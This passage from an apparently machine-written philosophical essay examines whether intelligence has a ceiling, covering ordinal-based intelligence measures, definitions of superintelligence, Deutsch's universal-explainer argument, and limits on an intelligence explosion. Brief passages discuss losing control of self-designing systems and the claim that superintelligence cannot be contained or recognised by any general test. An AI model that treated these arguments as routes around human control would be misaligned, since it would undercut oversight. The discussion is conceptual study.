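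It follows that there can't be an endless series of agents in which each knows the program and the truthfulness of the next, because their ordinals would have to decrease forever, which is impossible. The first step down from ω, for instance, must be to a finite number, such as a million, and then at most a million steps remain. William Reinhardt had shown in 1985 that no agent can know both its own program and its own truthfulness. This also follows here, since such an agent would have to be more intelligent than itself.

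Walsh mentions an apparent counterexample, an endless series of consistent theories, each weaker than the last by the usual measure. Alexander replies that examples like this work only in weaker languages. His agents can talk about ordinal programs, a notion the language of arithmetic can't define.

Alexander applies the theorem to machines that design machines. A designer presumably knows the program it has written. If it wants its product to be highly intelligent, it should make sure that the product doesn't believe mathematical falsehoods. By the theorem, the designer is then more intelligent than its product. Alexander concludes that under these assumptions one system can't design a more intelligent one, let alone start an intelligence explosion. He adds that even someone who rejects the measure has to accept that such a series of designers must end.

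Later designs could still be faster and better at solving problems than earlier ones. Alexander claims only that they would have to know less. He describes his conclusion as a reason for scepticism about an intelligence explosion, not proof that one is impossible.

### What a designer has to know

The weakest assumption is that the designer knows its product is truthful. A designer can try to make a truthful machine without knowing whether it has succeeded. Programmers usually test their software and accept some risk of errors, and a teacher can train a student to become the better mathematician even if the teacher doesn't know that the student is infallible. Knowledge doesn't come in degrees in Alexander's theory, so the theorem doesn't apply to a designer that is only 99.9 per cent sure its product is truthful.

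Alexander discusses a machine that copies itself. The copy is exactly as intelligent as the original. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because a machine that knows its own program can't also know that the copy is truthful.

Suppose the same machine, X, is truthful and knows its own program. It can then write Q, the program that prints every ordinal program X recognises. It can also build a copy of itself with one extra belief, that Q is an ordinal program. This belief is true because X is truthful, so the copy is truthful too, and it is more intelligent than X on Alexander's measure. X designed the copy alone and knows every line of its program, but can't know that the extra belief is true.

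This is essentially Turing's step of adding a system's consistency as an axiom. The new machine can repeat it, so a series of lone designers can go on producing more intelligent machines for ever. Alexander's scale has no top for mechanical agents. The theorem is compatible with this, because it shows only that a designer can't know both the program and the truthfulness of a more intelligent machine it designs.

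The climb that is still possible isn't necessarily impressive. Every machine in the series uses the same recipe, so an outside agent that knew the first machine's program, and knew that the machine was truthful, could work out that all the others are too. It could then write one program that prints every ordinal program any of them recognises, which would rank the agent above the whole series. Ranking above that agent would take either a new idea or more trust.

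### Learning from the world and from other designers

The theorem compares agents that learn nothing new, but a machine might learn more after it leaves its designer. In an example based on one of Alexander's, a mathematics professor whom the machine trusts tells it that a certain program for ε₀ is an ordinal program. If the designer never met the professor, the machine may now be more intelligent than its designer.

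Alexander replies that at any given moment the machine has made only finitely many observations, so we could tell the designer what they were before comparing the two, and the theorem would apply again. But that designer would know more than the one that built the machine. It would also have to know that what the professor said was true, or it would no longer know that the machine is truthful. The reply shows that the machine can't outrank a designer that learns everything the machine learns and knows that it is true. A designer that has stayed in its empty room may well fall behind, much as a program that rewrites itself in isolation gains almost no new information.

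Alexander accepts a second exception. Two designers could each write half of a machine's program and keep their half secret. Neither would know the whole program, so the machine could be more intelligent than both. Each designer could still know that the machine is truthful if that designer trusted the other designer to write the other half properly. Alexander compares this to the Knight-Darwin law in biology, which holds that no line of organisms can go on for ever with only one parent in each generation. Even plants that normally fertilise themselves occasionally cross with others.

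Having two designers doesn't always help. If a single earlier machine made both designers, and could work out the final machine's program and truthfulness from theirs, the final machine must rank below that earlier machine.

If the designers later showed each other their halves, and still knew that the machine was truthful, both would immediately become more intelligent than the machine, because each would gain whatever the other had put into it. So secrecy matters only because it stops the designers from learning from what they have made.

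Alexander suggests, while calling the idea speculative, that people worried about losing control of such systems could limit how many kinds they build. If there were only one kind, the theorem would limit what it could produce by itself. That would be a poor safeguard, because the system could still use the extra-belief method or learn from people.

### Whether recognising ordinals is intelligence

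Alexander doesn't claim to have found the one true measure, and he allows that "mathematical-knowledge-level" might be a better name. He argues that naming large ordinals takes intelligence. Anyone who knows the facts and techniques behind one ordinal program can apply them again to get further ones. But to go beyond everything reachable this way, an agent needs a new idea, which involves spotting patterns, generalising and being creative.

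This seems right about an agent that discovers large ordinals for itself. But the measure depends only on what an agent knows, and an agent can be given knowledge. A programmer could write a very simple machine that starts with one fact, that a certain program for a huge ordinal is an ordinal program, and only draws logical conclusions from it. This machine could outrank every mathematician who had never encountered that ordinal, although all the creativity was the programmer's. Someone who heard about ε₀ from a professor would also get the same credit as someone who discovered it. Alexander mentions that some very intelligent people don't know what ordinals are, and suggests telling them the definition before testing them. That would make the test fairer to them, but it wouldn't separate what an agent works out from what it was given.

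The measure also leaves out a great deal of mathematics. Alexander likens it to how proof theorists measure systems of axioms. On their most common measure, a system's ordinal is the smallest one at least as large as every ordering of a certain kind that the system can prove has no infinite descending sequence. The standard axioms of arithmetic, suitably extended to cover such orderings, have the ordinal ε₀. Walsh notes that adding true statements of a certain form, which covers every statement of arithmetic, leaves this ordinal unchanged. If Goldbach's conjecture and the twin prime conjecture are both true, adding them as axioms would not change the ordinal.

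Turing's trick shows how this can happen. A program can print the programs for 0, 1, 2 and so on while also checking even numbers, and print itself if it finds a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture. It is an ordinal program if and only if the conjecture is true. An agent that recognises it as one has solved a problem that has been open since 1742. But the program's ordinal is only ω, so the agent gets no more credit than for recognising a simple loop.

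## What superintelligence means with and without a ceiling

Legg and Hutter's theory has a most intelligent agent, AIXI, while Alexander's scale has no highest mechanical agent. Most definitions of superintelligence are compatible with either result because they compare a machine with humans rather than with the best possible mind.

### Definitions that use people as the yardstick

I. J. Good's definition is the oldest. In the 1965 passage that Ord quotes, an ultraintelligent machine can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". The machine has to be far above the best person, whether or not something even more intelligent is possible. But Good's wording requires a lot of room for improvement on human performance in every intellectual activity, and some activities don't have it. No machine can far surpass a careful child at noughts and crosses, for example,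 because the child can already play perfectly.

Genewein and colleagues allow for such cases by requiring a superintelligence to have superhuman ability in "virtually all" tasks and domains of human interest. This excludes AlphaGo and AlphaFold, which are superhuman only at Go and at predicting protein structures, respectively. Current systems already exceed people in many respects, so Genewein and colleagues expect the first system that matches a typical person in all areas to already be superhuman at many tasks.

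In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom describes three forms:

- A speed superintelligence can do everything a human mind can do, but much faster. At a thousand times human speed, it would get through a forty-year career in about two weeks.
- A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds that together far outperform any existing system. Bostrom's comparison includes companies and scientific communities, so a good research institute does not qualify just because it knows more than any of its members.
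- A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a person and vastly better at thinking. Bostrom compares the gap to the one between people and other animals.

The speed and collective forms don't require any thought that a person couldn't have. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) combines them in what it calls a bare baseline: many AI systems, each much more capable than the top human expert, with enormous memories and excellent coordination, all running at 100 times human speed. More and faster hardware might produce something like this even if human reasoning were as good as reasoning can be. Only the quality form depends on whether better kinds of thinking exist.

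Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind rank systems by the share of people they outperform. As *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) summarises the levels, a "competent" system reaches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an "expert" system reaches the 90th, and a "superhuman" system outperforms everyone. The program Stockfish is superhuman in this sense, but only at chess.

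This scale has a top whether or not intelligence does, because its highest level means outperforming every person. If the best person solves 60 problems out of 100, a system that solves 61 and a system that solves all 100 are both at that level.

*Exploring the Constraints on Artificial General Intelligence* (2022) gives a more formal definition, which compares a system with a representative human player across a set of games. The system is superhuman if it outperforms the player in at least one game, the player never outperforms it, and human experts never judge its strategy to be below average. A system that only draws at noughts and crosses can therefore still qualify. But a system that was slightly better than people at draughts and exactly as good at everything else would also qualify, although hardly anyone would call it superintelligent.

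### Definitions that depend on the top

*An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) also compares systems with people, but adds conditions that depend on where the limits are. A superintelligent system must beat teams of human experts on every type of task by a statistically significant margin. It must also come close to the maximum on measures of coordination and physical action, and its self-improvement must keep speeding up.

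The margin is the system's average lead divided by the standard error of that lead. Suppose a system leads by half a point on average, and the lead typically varies by 10 points from task to task. With 100 tasks, the standard error is 1 and the margin is 0.5. With 10,000 tasks, the standard error is 0.1 and the margin is 5, above the suggested threshold of 2. The average lead is still half a point, so a large margin shows that a lead is real, but the lead may still be small.

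Oddly, the condition on self-improvement means that a system that had reached the highest possible level would stop being superintelligent, because it could not improve any further. The proposal measures improvement on rescaled scores such as ln(q/(1 − q)). Like Hutter's 1/(1 − I), this scale has no upper limit, so a system could keep accelerating on it as it approached a perfect score. The definition is therefore compatible with a ceiling only if systems never reach it.

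Heninger and Johnson define superintelligence as something with arbitrarily high cognitive ability, or arbitrarily large amounts of computing power and memory, that still obeys the laws of physics. Their definition doesn't refer to people. They point out that any limit on such a thing also applies to everything less intelligent, which makes the definition useful for proving limits, such as those that follow from chaos.

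If ability has no ceiling, no single agent fits this description, for the same reason that no single number is arbitrarily large. Every agent has a particular level of ability, and another could have more. The claim that a superintelligence can't predict next year's weather still makes sense, because it means that no agent can, however able. But we can't use the definition to decide whether a particular machine is superintelligent.

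### Deutsch's argument against a higher kind of mind

The physicist David Deutsch, who founded the theory of quantum computing, denies that any mind could understand things that people are inherently unable to understand. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in the interview *David Deutsch*, asked him why he expects AI to be no more fundamentally intelligent than people. Together with passages from his book *The Beginning of Infinity*, which the forum discussion *David Deutsch on universal explainers and AI* quotes, his answer amounts to this argument:

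1. A human brain is a general-purpose computer. Apart from limits on speed and memory, it can run any program that anything else can run.
2. Technology can remove those limits. If someone builds a computer that thinks faster than a brain, people can use the same technology to speed up their own thinking.
3. Specialised hardware makes no lasting difference. If some creature has a part of its brain for mathematical insight, or for love, that part works by sending signals and changing the concentrations of chemicals. A device that worked out the same signals could do the same job in a human brain.
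4. If we still couldn't understand something that another mind could, no hardware would help. Deutsch thinks this would amount to saying that the world can't be explained, and that we might as well believe in Persephone, whose myth the Greeks used to explain the seasons.
5. Other minds can therefore differ from ours only in speed, memory and knowledge.

Deutsch calls people universal explainers, because he thinks they can understand any explanation that anyone can. He guesses that every true AI would be one too. In his view, people acquired this ability in a single jump, and an AI would have to do the same, though he calls some of this a tentative assumption.

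On this view, there is a ceiling on what a mind can understand in principle, and people have already reached it. But Deutsch also holds that knowledge can grow without end. The two claims are consistent. Similarly, all general-purpose computers can run the same programs, but nobody will ever finish writing new ones. Alexander's endless series of agents is also consistent with this view, because although each agent recognises ordinals that the previous one doesn't, someone could tell the previous one about them.

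Patel asked how knowledge could grow forever if only a finite amount of matter is within our reach. Deutsch replied that cosmologists change their theories about once a decade, and he guessed that there is no such limit. If there is one, he said, it comes from the universe and not the human mind, and we would still decide how to use the finite computing available. This is a fair distinction, but it makes endless growth depend on physics that nobody has established, and on the standard view of dark energy, learning eventually stops.

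The first step of the argument is better supported. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (Fox, 2024) explains the hypothesis behind it, which Deutsch helped to formulate in 1985: a computer program can calculate anything that any physical process can. As far as we know, everything obeys quantum mechanics. A quantum computer can simulate any quantum system, and an ordinary computer can simulate a quantum computer, though it may take exponentially longer. Nobody can prove the hypothesis, since it concerns the physical world. If someone did find a natural process that solves the halting problem, people could presumably use it too.

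### Whether running a program amounts to understanding

In 1980 the philosopher John Searle imagined a person who knows no Chinese sitting in a room with a book of rules. People pass in questions in Chinese, and the person follows the rules to write good answers without understanding a word. If the rules described the mind of an alien physicist, someone with enough paper could work through all the alien's thoughts about a new theory and still have no idea what the theory was, though the simulated alien might understand it.

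A participant in *David Deutsch on universal explainers and AI* made a similar point using the Ackermann function, which grows extremely fast. With an infinite notebook and unlimited time, the participant could calculate A(5,5), but that would have little to do with understanding the result. Deutsch quoted Einstein as saying "My pencil and I are more clever than I", and another participant replied that this worked for Einstein because the important results ended up back in his head.

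Deutsch doesn't say that computing is the same as understanding. If they were the same, he wouldn't need a separate idea of universal explainers. His third step also allows us to add hardware to the brain itself, so that the new thoughts become our own. The participant who discussed Einstein's pencil accepted that a gradually enlarged mind might come to understand anything. But the original person might still be unable to follow its explanations, just as a child in kindergarten can't follow semiconductor physics. If so, people could become a higher kind of mind, but they aren't one already.

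Deutsch himself told Patel that changing the connections between an ape's neurons could probably give it a fully human intellect, even though it has much less memory than a person. An ape's brain would then be general-purpose hardware too. But no ape understands quantum theory, so even with suitable hardware, what a mind can understand depends on the program it runs. The first three steps don't show that the human program is already universal.

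In *Creative blocks*, an essay on artificial intelligence, Deutsch writes that the ability that sets human brains apart is qualitatively different from every other function, and that we can't specify it the way we specify other attributes of programs. Without a specification, it is hard to check whether people have this ability in full or whether it comes in degrees.

In one American survey, between 21 and 24 per cent of adults were at the lowest level of literacy, and couldn't perform tasks such as finding the expiry date on a driving licence. Patel asked Deutsch whether these people could have invented the theory of quantum computing. Deutsch answered that a problem affecting so many people must lie in their software, meaning their culture, interests and ideas, which can change. As an example, he said that several of his relatives had to migrate and quickly learned languages they had never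 wanted to speak. He may be right, but learning a language that millions of people speak is much weaker evidence than he needs for a claim about every possible explanation.

The fourth step goes too far, because if aliens can explain something, it has an explanation, even if we can't understand it. Deutsch's better argument is that anyone who calls something impossible should explain why, as logicians have done for undecidable problems. "Perhaps some things are beyond us" explains nothing, and one could say it about any subject. Deutsch's argument is a good reason not to assume that a higher kind of mind exists, but it doesn't show that there can't be one.

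### Whether enough time removes the difference

Deutsch accepts that people couldn't solve some problems within the age of the universe. His example is the travelling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest route through a set of cities and back to the start. With 60 cities, there are about 7 × 10^79 possible routes, far too many to check one by one. But with better methods, a team of mathematicians proved in 2006 that they had found the shortest route through 85,900 points, using about 136 years of computer time. Deutsch would say that they had more knowledge than someone who checks every route, and that anyone could learn their method.

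Speed and memory are harder to share. Suppose an argument has 10^15 steps. A person who checked one step per second would need about 32 million years, while a machine a billion times faster would finish in 12 days. Both can follow the argument in principle, but only the machine could finish checking whether it is correct. *The Fallacy of Universal Intelligence* (2025), a blog post about Deutsch's view, compares that view to the claim that all general-purpose computers are equally capable. Fox similarly asks us to imagine ChatGPT taking a year to answer each question. The answers might be impressive, but we would probably think it less intelligent.

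Taking longer can also make a problem impossible to solve. *At the Frontier of Knowledge* (2010) points out that people may have to solve one problem to preserve the conditions for working on others. If a disease will kill everyone in five years and a community needs ten to find a cure, the community will never find one, however good its methods are.

Deutsch can reply that people will adopt the faster machine's technology. That reply assumes that they can get the technology and have time to adapt, and Patel doubted that anyone could expand a brain's speed and memory so easily. But even if Deutsch is right, his argument only rules out minds that understand things people never could. A machine that surpassed us only in speed, memory and knowledge could still be far better than every person at nearly every intellectual task. It would be what Bostrom calls a speed superintelligence, and would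 come about as close to meeting Good's definition as anything could.

### Thoughts that people may be unable to have

The philosopher Colin McGinn thinks some problems are permanently beyond us. *Human intelligence* (Boudry, 2019) describes his idea of "cognitive closure": just as a dog will never understand prime numbers, people may never understand how the brain produces consciousness, even though there is a natural explanation. According to The Transmitter, a neuroscience magazine, McGinn's reason is that our capacity for perception limits the concepts we can form.

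McGinn's essay *Limits of Intelligence* gives a further example, based on Thomas Nagel's question of what it is like to be a bat. However clever we are, we can't work out what it is like to navigate by echoes, though we could find out if someone gave us the experience. Deutsch could accept this, because his third step lets us add whatever hardware a bat has. The example also gives little support to the idea of a higher intelligence, since a superintelligence that had never used echolocation would have the same problem.

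Boudry notes that "closed" could mean that we never find the right theory, or that we find it but never really understand it. In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*, a computer calculates that the answer to the ultimate question is 42, and nobody knows what this means. Quantum mechanics may be a little like this. It makes extremely accurate predictions, but the physicist Richard Feynman said nobody understands it. A superintelligence might therefore find quantum mechanics obvious without being able to predict anything that physicists can't.

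Boudry also imagines alien anthropologists visiting Earth 40,000 years ago. They would have found people without writing or mathematics, and might have concluded that humans would never understand most of the cosmos. Human biology has hardly changed since then, but people have learned about DNA, black holes and the curvature of space by using instruments, mathematics and the work of earlier generations. Anyone who claims that humans can never solve a problem therefore has to show that no combination of such tools could ever help.

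Another reply, from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, is that a dog can't even understand the question of whether there is a largest prime, whereas people understand the questions supposedly beyond them. Boudry doubts that a question could make perfect sense to us if we could never reach its answer, but logic provides such questions. If a program could list everything an agent could ever know, then some programs never halt although the agent can never know this, and the question "does it halt?" is easy to understand. This limit applies to artificial minds as well, so it doesn't show that they belong to a higher kind.

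Dennett's reply also doesn't cover questions that we can't ask. Wolpert (2022) argues in *What can we know about that which we cannot even imagine?* that human language is severely limited, and asks whether mathematics has the same limits because it is deeply grounded in language. An extract published by the Santa Fe Institute describes his dog, which can fetch a ball but presumably can't imagine that its food tin is made from processed rocks. There may be facts that we can't imagine either.

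Deutsch's best answer is the universality of computation. Ordinary written language can describe any program, so it can also describe how to use any other language that a program can handle. We could therefore write down whatever an alien could, though we might not understand it. People 40,000 years ago could not have asked about the curvature of space either, but their descendants learned to, which weakens the comparison with dogs. Boudry calls it arrogant to presume that some unknown questions will always remain unknown, because we can say nothing about them. But Wolpert also suggests that we might get past our limits by meeting an alien intelligence or building a computer that explores what its makers can't comprehend. If such a computer worked, it would be a quality superintelligence, at least until people learned what it had found.

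McGinn thinks that intelligence has a ceiling and that people are about nine tenths of the way to it. He argues that reality is limited, so once we know all there is to know, there is nothing left to be intelligent about. Similarly, once you know the rules of draughts, you can only get so good at it. He says there is only so much logic to know, and doubts that even godlike aliens would be much better than people at arithmetic or chess.

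Draughts is a good example, since a computer proof in 2007 showed that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw. Chess is a worse one, because programs already play far better than any person. Logic is even worse for McGinn's argument, because Alonzo Church and Turing independently proved in 1936 that no program can decide, for every statement of ordinary logic, whether it is logically valid. Gödel's theorem implies that no program can list all the truths of arithmetic without also listing falsehoods. There will always be more mathematics to discover, even if physics has a final theory.

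### Where an intelligence explosion might stop

Ord lists several limits that could end an intelligence explosion among machines that improve themselves, any of which might come first.

| Source of the limit | What it would leave open |
|---|---|
| Intelligence itself | Nothing more intelligent is possible |
| Resources | An agent with more matter and energy could do better |
| Type of hardware | Even the best silicon chip may be far below what physics allows |
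| Type of algorithm | Even the best neural network may waste much of its computing power |
| Training data | The data may lack knowledge that depends on context or that people can't put into words |
| The first system | Its own flaws may stop the process earlier still |

An explosion can also be extremely fast without reaching any of these limits. In 1985 Solomonoff considered machines that do the research needed to double computing speeds. If the first doubling takes two years, the machines, now twice as fast, complete the second in one year, the third in six months, and so on. The total time approaches four years, by which point the speed would be infinite. Ord replies that each round almost certainly has some minimum length, since someone has to design, build or train something.

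Suppose each doubling of speed takes at least one month. The first five doublings take 24, 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months, or 46.5 months in total. Speed then doubles every month, so a year later it is 4,096 times higher but still finite. Ord expects growth of this kind to speed up as machines take over the research, continue at a steady rate, and then level off as it nears some limit.

Even infinite speed might not produce a superintelligence. Ord notes that much recent progress has come from training on problems whose answers a computer can check. Where a computer can't check the answers, unlimited computing power might not help current types of system much. They could be infinitely efficient in one sense without being more capable than people in every area.

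This is why Ord warns against treating the end of an intelligence explosion as omniscience. A system that had stopped improving at the limits of its training data might often need to run experiments or fall for a bluff. Two explosions might also end at different levels. If one company's machines stalled because of their chips, a rival with better hardware could overtake them, which would be impossible if both had reached the limits of intelligence itself. All these systems might be far more capable than people, and so superintelligent by most definitions.

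### Whether a program could recognise superintelligence

*Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016) defines superintelligence as intelligence far beyond that of the most gifted people. It also assumes that a superintelligence would include a program that can run every other program. This is a modest requirement, which any laptop meets except for its limited memory. Fox discusses a 2021 version of the paper, which concludes that no general procedure can decide whether a machine is intelligent. The same reasoning applies to superintelligence.

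The argument is an instance of Rice's theorem. Let s be a superintelligent program. For any program p and input x, write a new program that first runs p on x and then does whatever s would do. The new program is superintelligent if and only if p halts on x, so a program D that could always determine whether a program is superintelligent would solve the halting problem. This assumes that at least one program is superintelligent, that D must be right about every program, and that superintelligence depends only on a program's answers, not on how long they take.

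Fox rejects the last assumption. If p takes a trillion years to halt, the new program gives excellent answers only after that, and few people would call it intelligent. Fox conjectures that intelligence always involves some limit on time. Rice's theorem doesn't apply to properties that involve time limits, so Fox concludes that the question remains open until someone defines intelligence more exactly.

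But a time limit doesn't guarantee that a general test exists. Suppose a program receives a question n letters long and runs p on x for n steps, then answers with nonsense if p has halted and as s would if it hasn't. This program is never much slower than s. If p never halts, all the program's answers are excellent, but if p halts after a million steps, the program fails on every question longer than a million letters. So if a superintelligence has to answer questions of every length well, D would again solve the halting problem.

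If the definition limits the length of the questions and the time for each answer, a test is possible in principle. We would need a complete list of acceptable answers and would have to ask every possible question. Nobody could do this in practice because there are too many possible questions, as we saw with the possible messages to Block's conversation machine.

The result means that we can't expect one test to correctly classify every machine that someone might build, including those designed to pass it. We can still recognise a particular superintelligence, just as we can see that a chess program beats every champion without having a general procedure. The result holds whether or not intelligence has a ceiling.

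### Definitions that work either way

For these definitions, how high a ceiling is matters more than whether one exists. The table shows whether a single agent could meet each definition if the highest possible ability were slightly above that of the most capable people, far above it, or unlimited.

| Definition | Slightly above | Far above | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outperforms every person at nearly all tasks | Yes | Yes | Yes |
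| Never worse than people and sometimes better | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Far surpasses every person at nearly all tasks | No | Yes | Yes |
| Far ahead of people and still improving faster and faster | No | Yes, until it reaches the limit | Yes |
| The most intelligent agent possible | Yes, if an agent can reach the limit | Yes, if an agent can reach the limit | No |

Only the first two definitions work in every case, and they specify little about how capable the system is. Good's definition, with "nearly all" in place of "all", is more informative and fails only if people are already close to the limit at too many tasks. It would not fail just because people are close to the limit in one respect. Even if Chollet is right that people learn from experience almost as efficiently as possible, a machine could far surpass them by having more experience or working faster.

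Definitions that compare machines with people also need to state which people, and which tools they may use. Deutsch's second step implies that people could catch up with a superintelligence by adopting its technology. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* tests machines and teams of experts under the same conditions, which is a reasonable way to make the comparison fair. Good's "any man however clever" doesn't specify the tools, which make a great difference, because an average player with a chess program on their phone can already beat the world champion.
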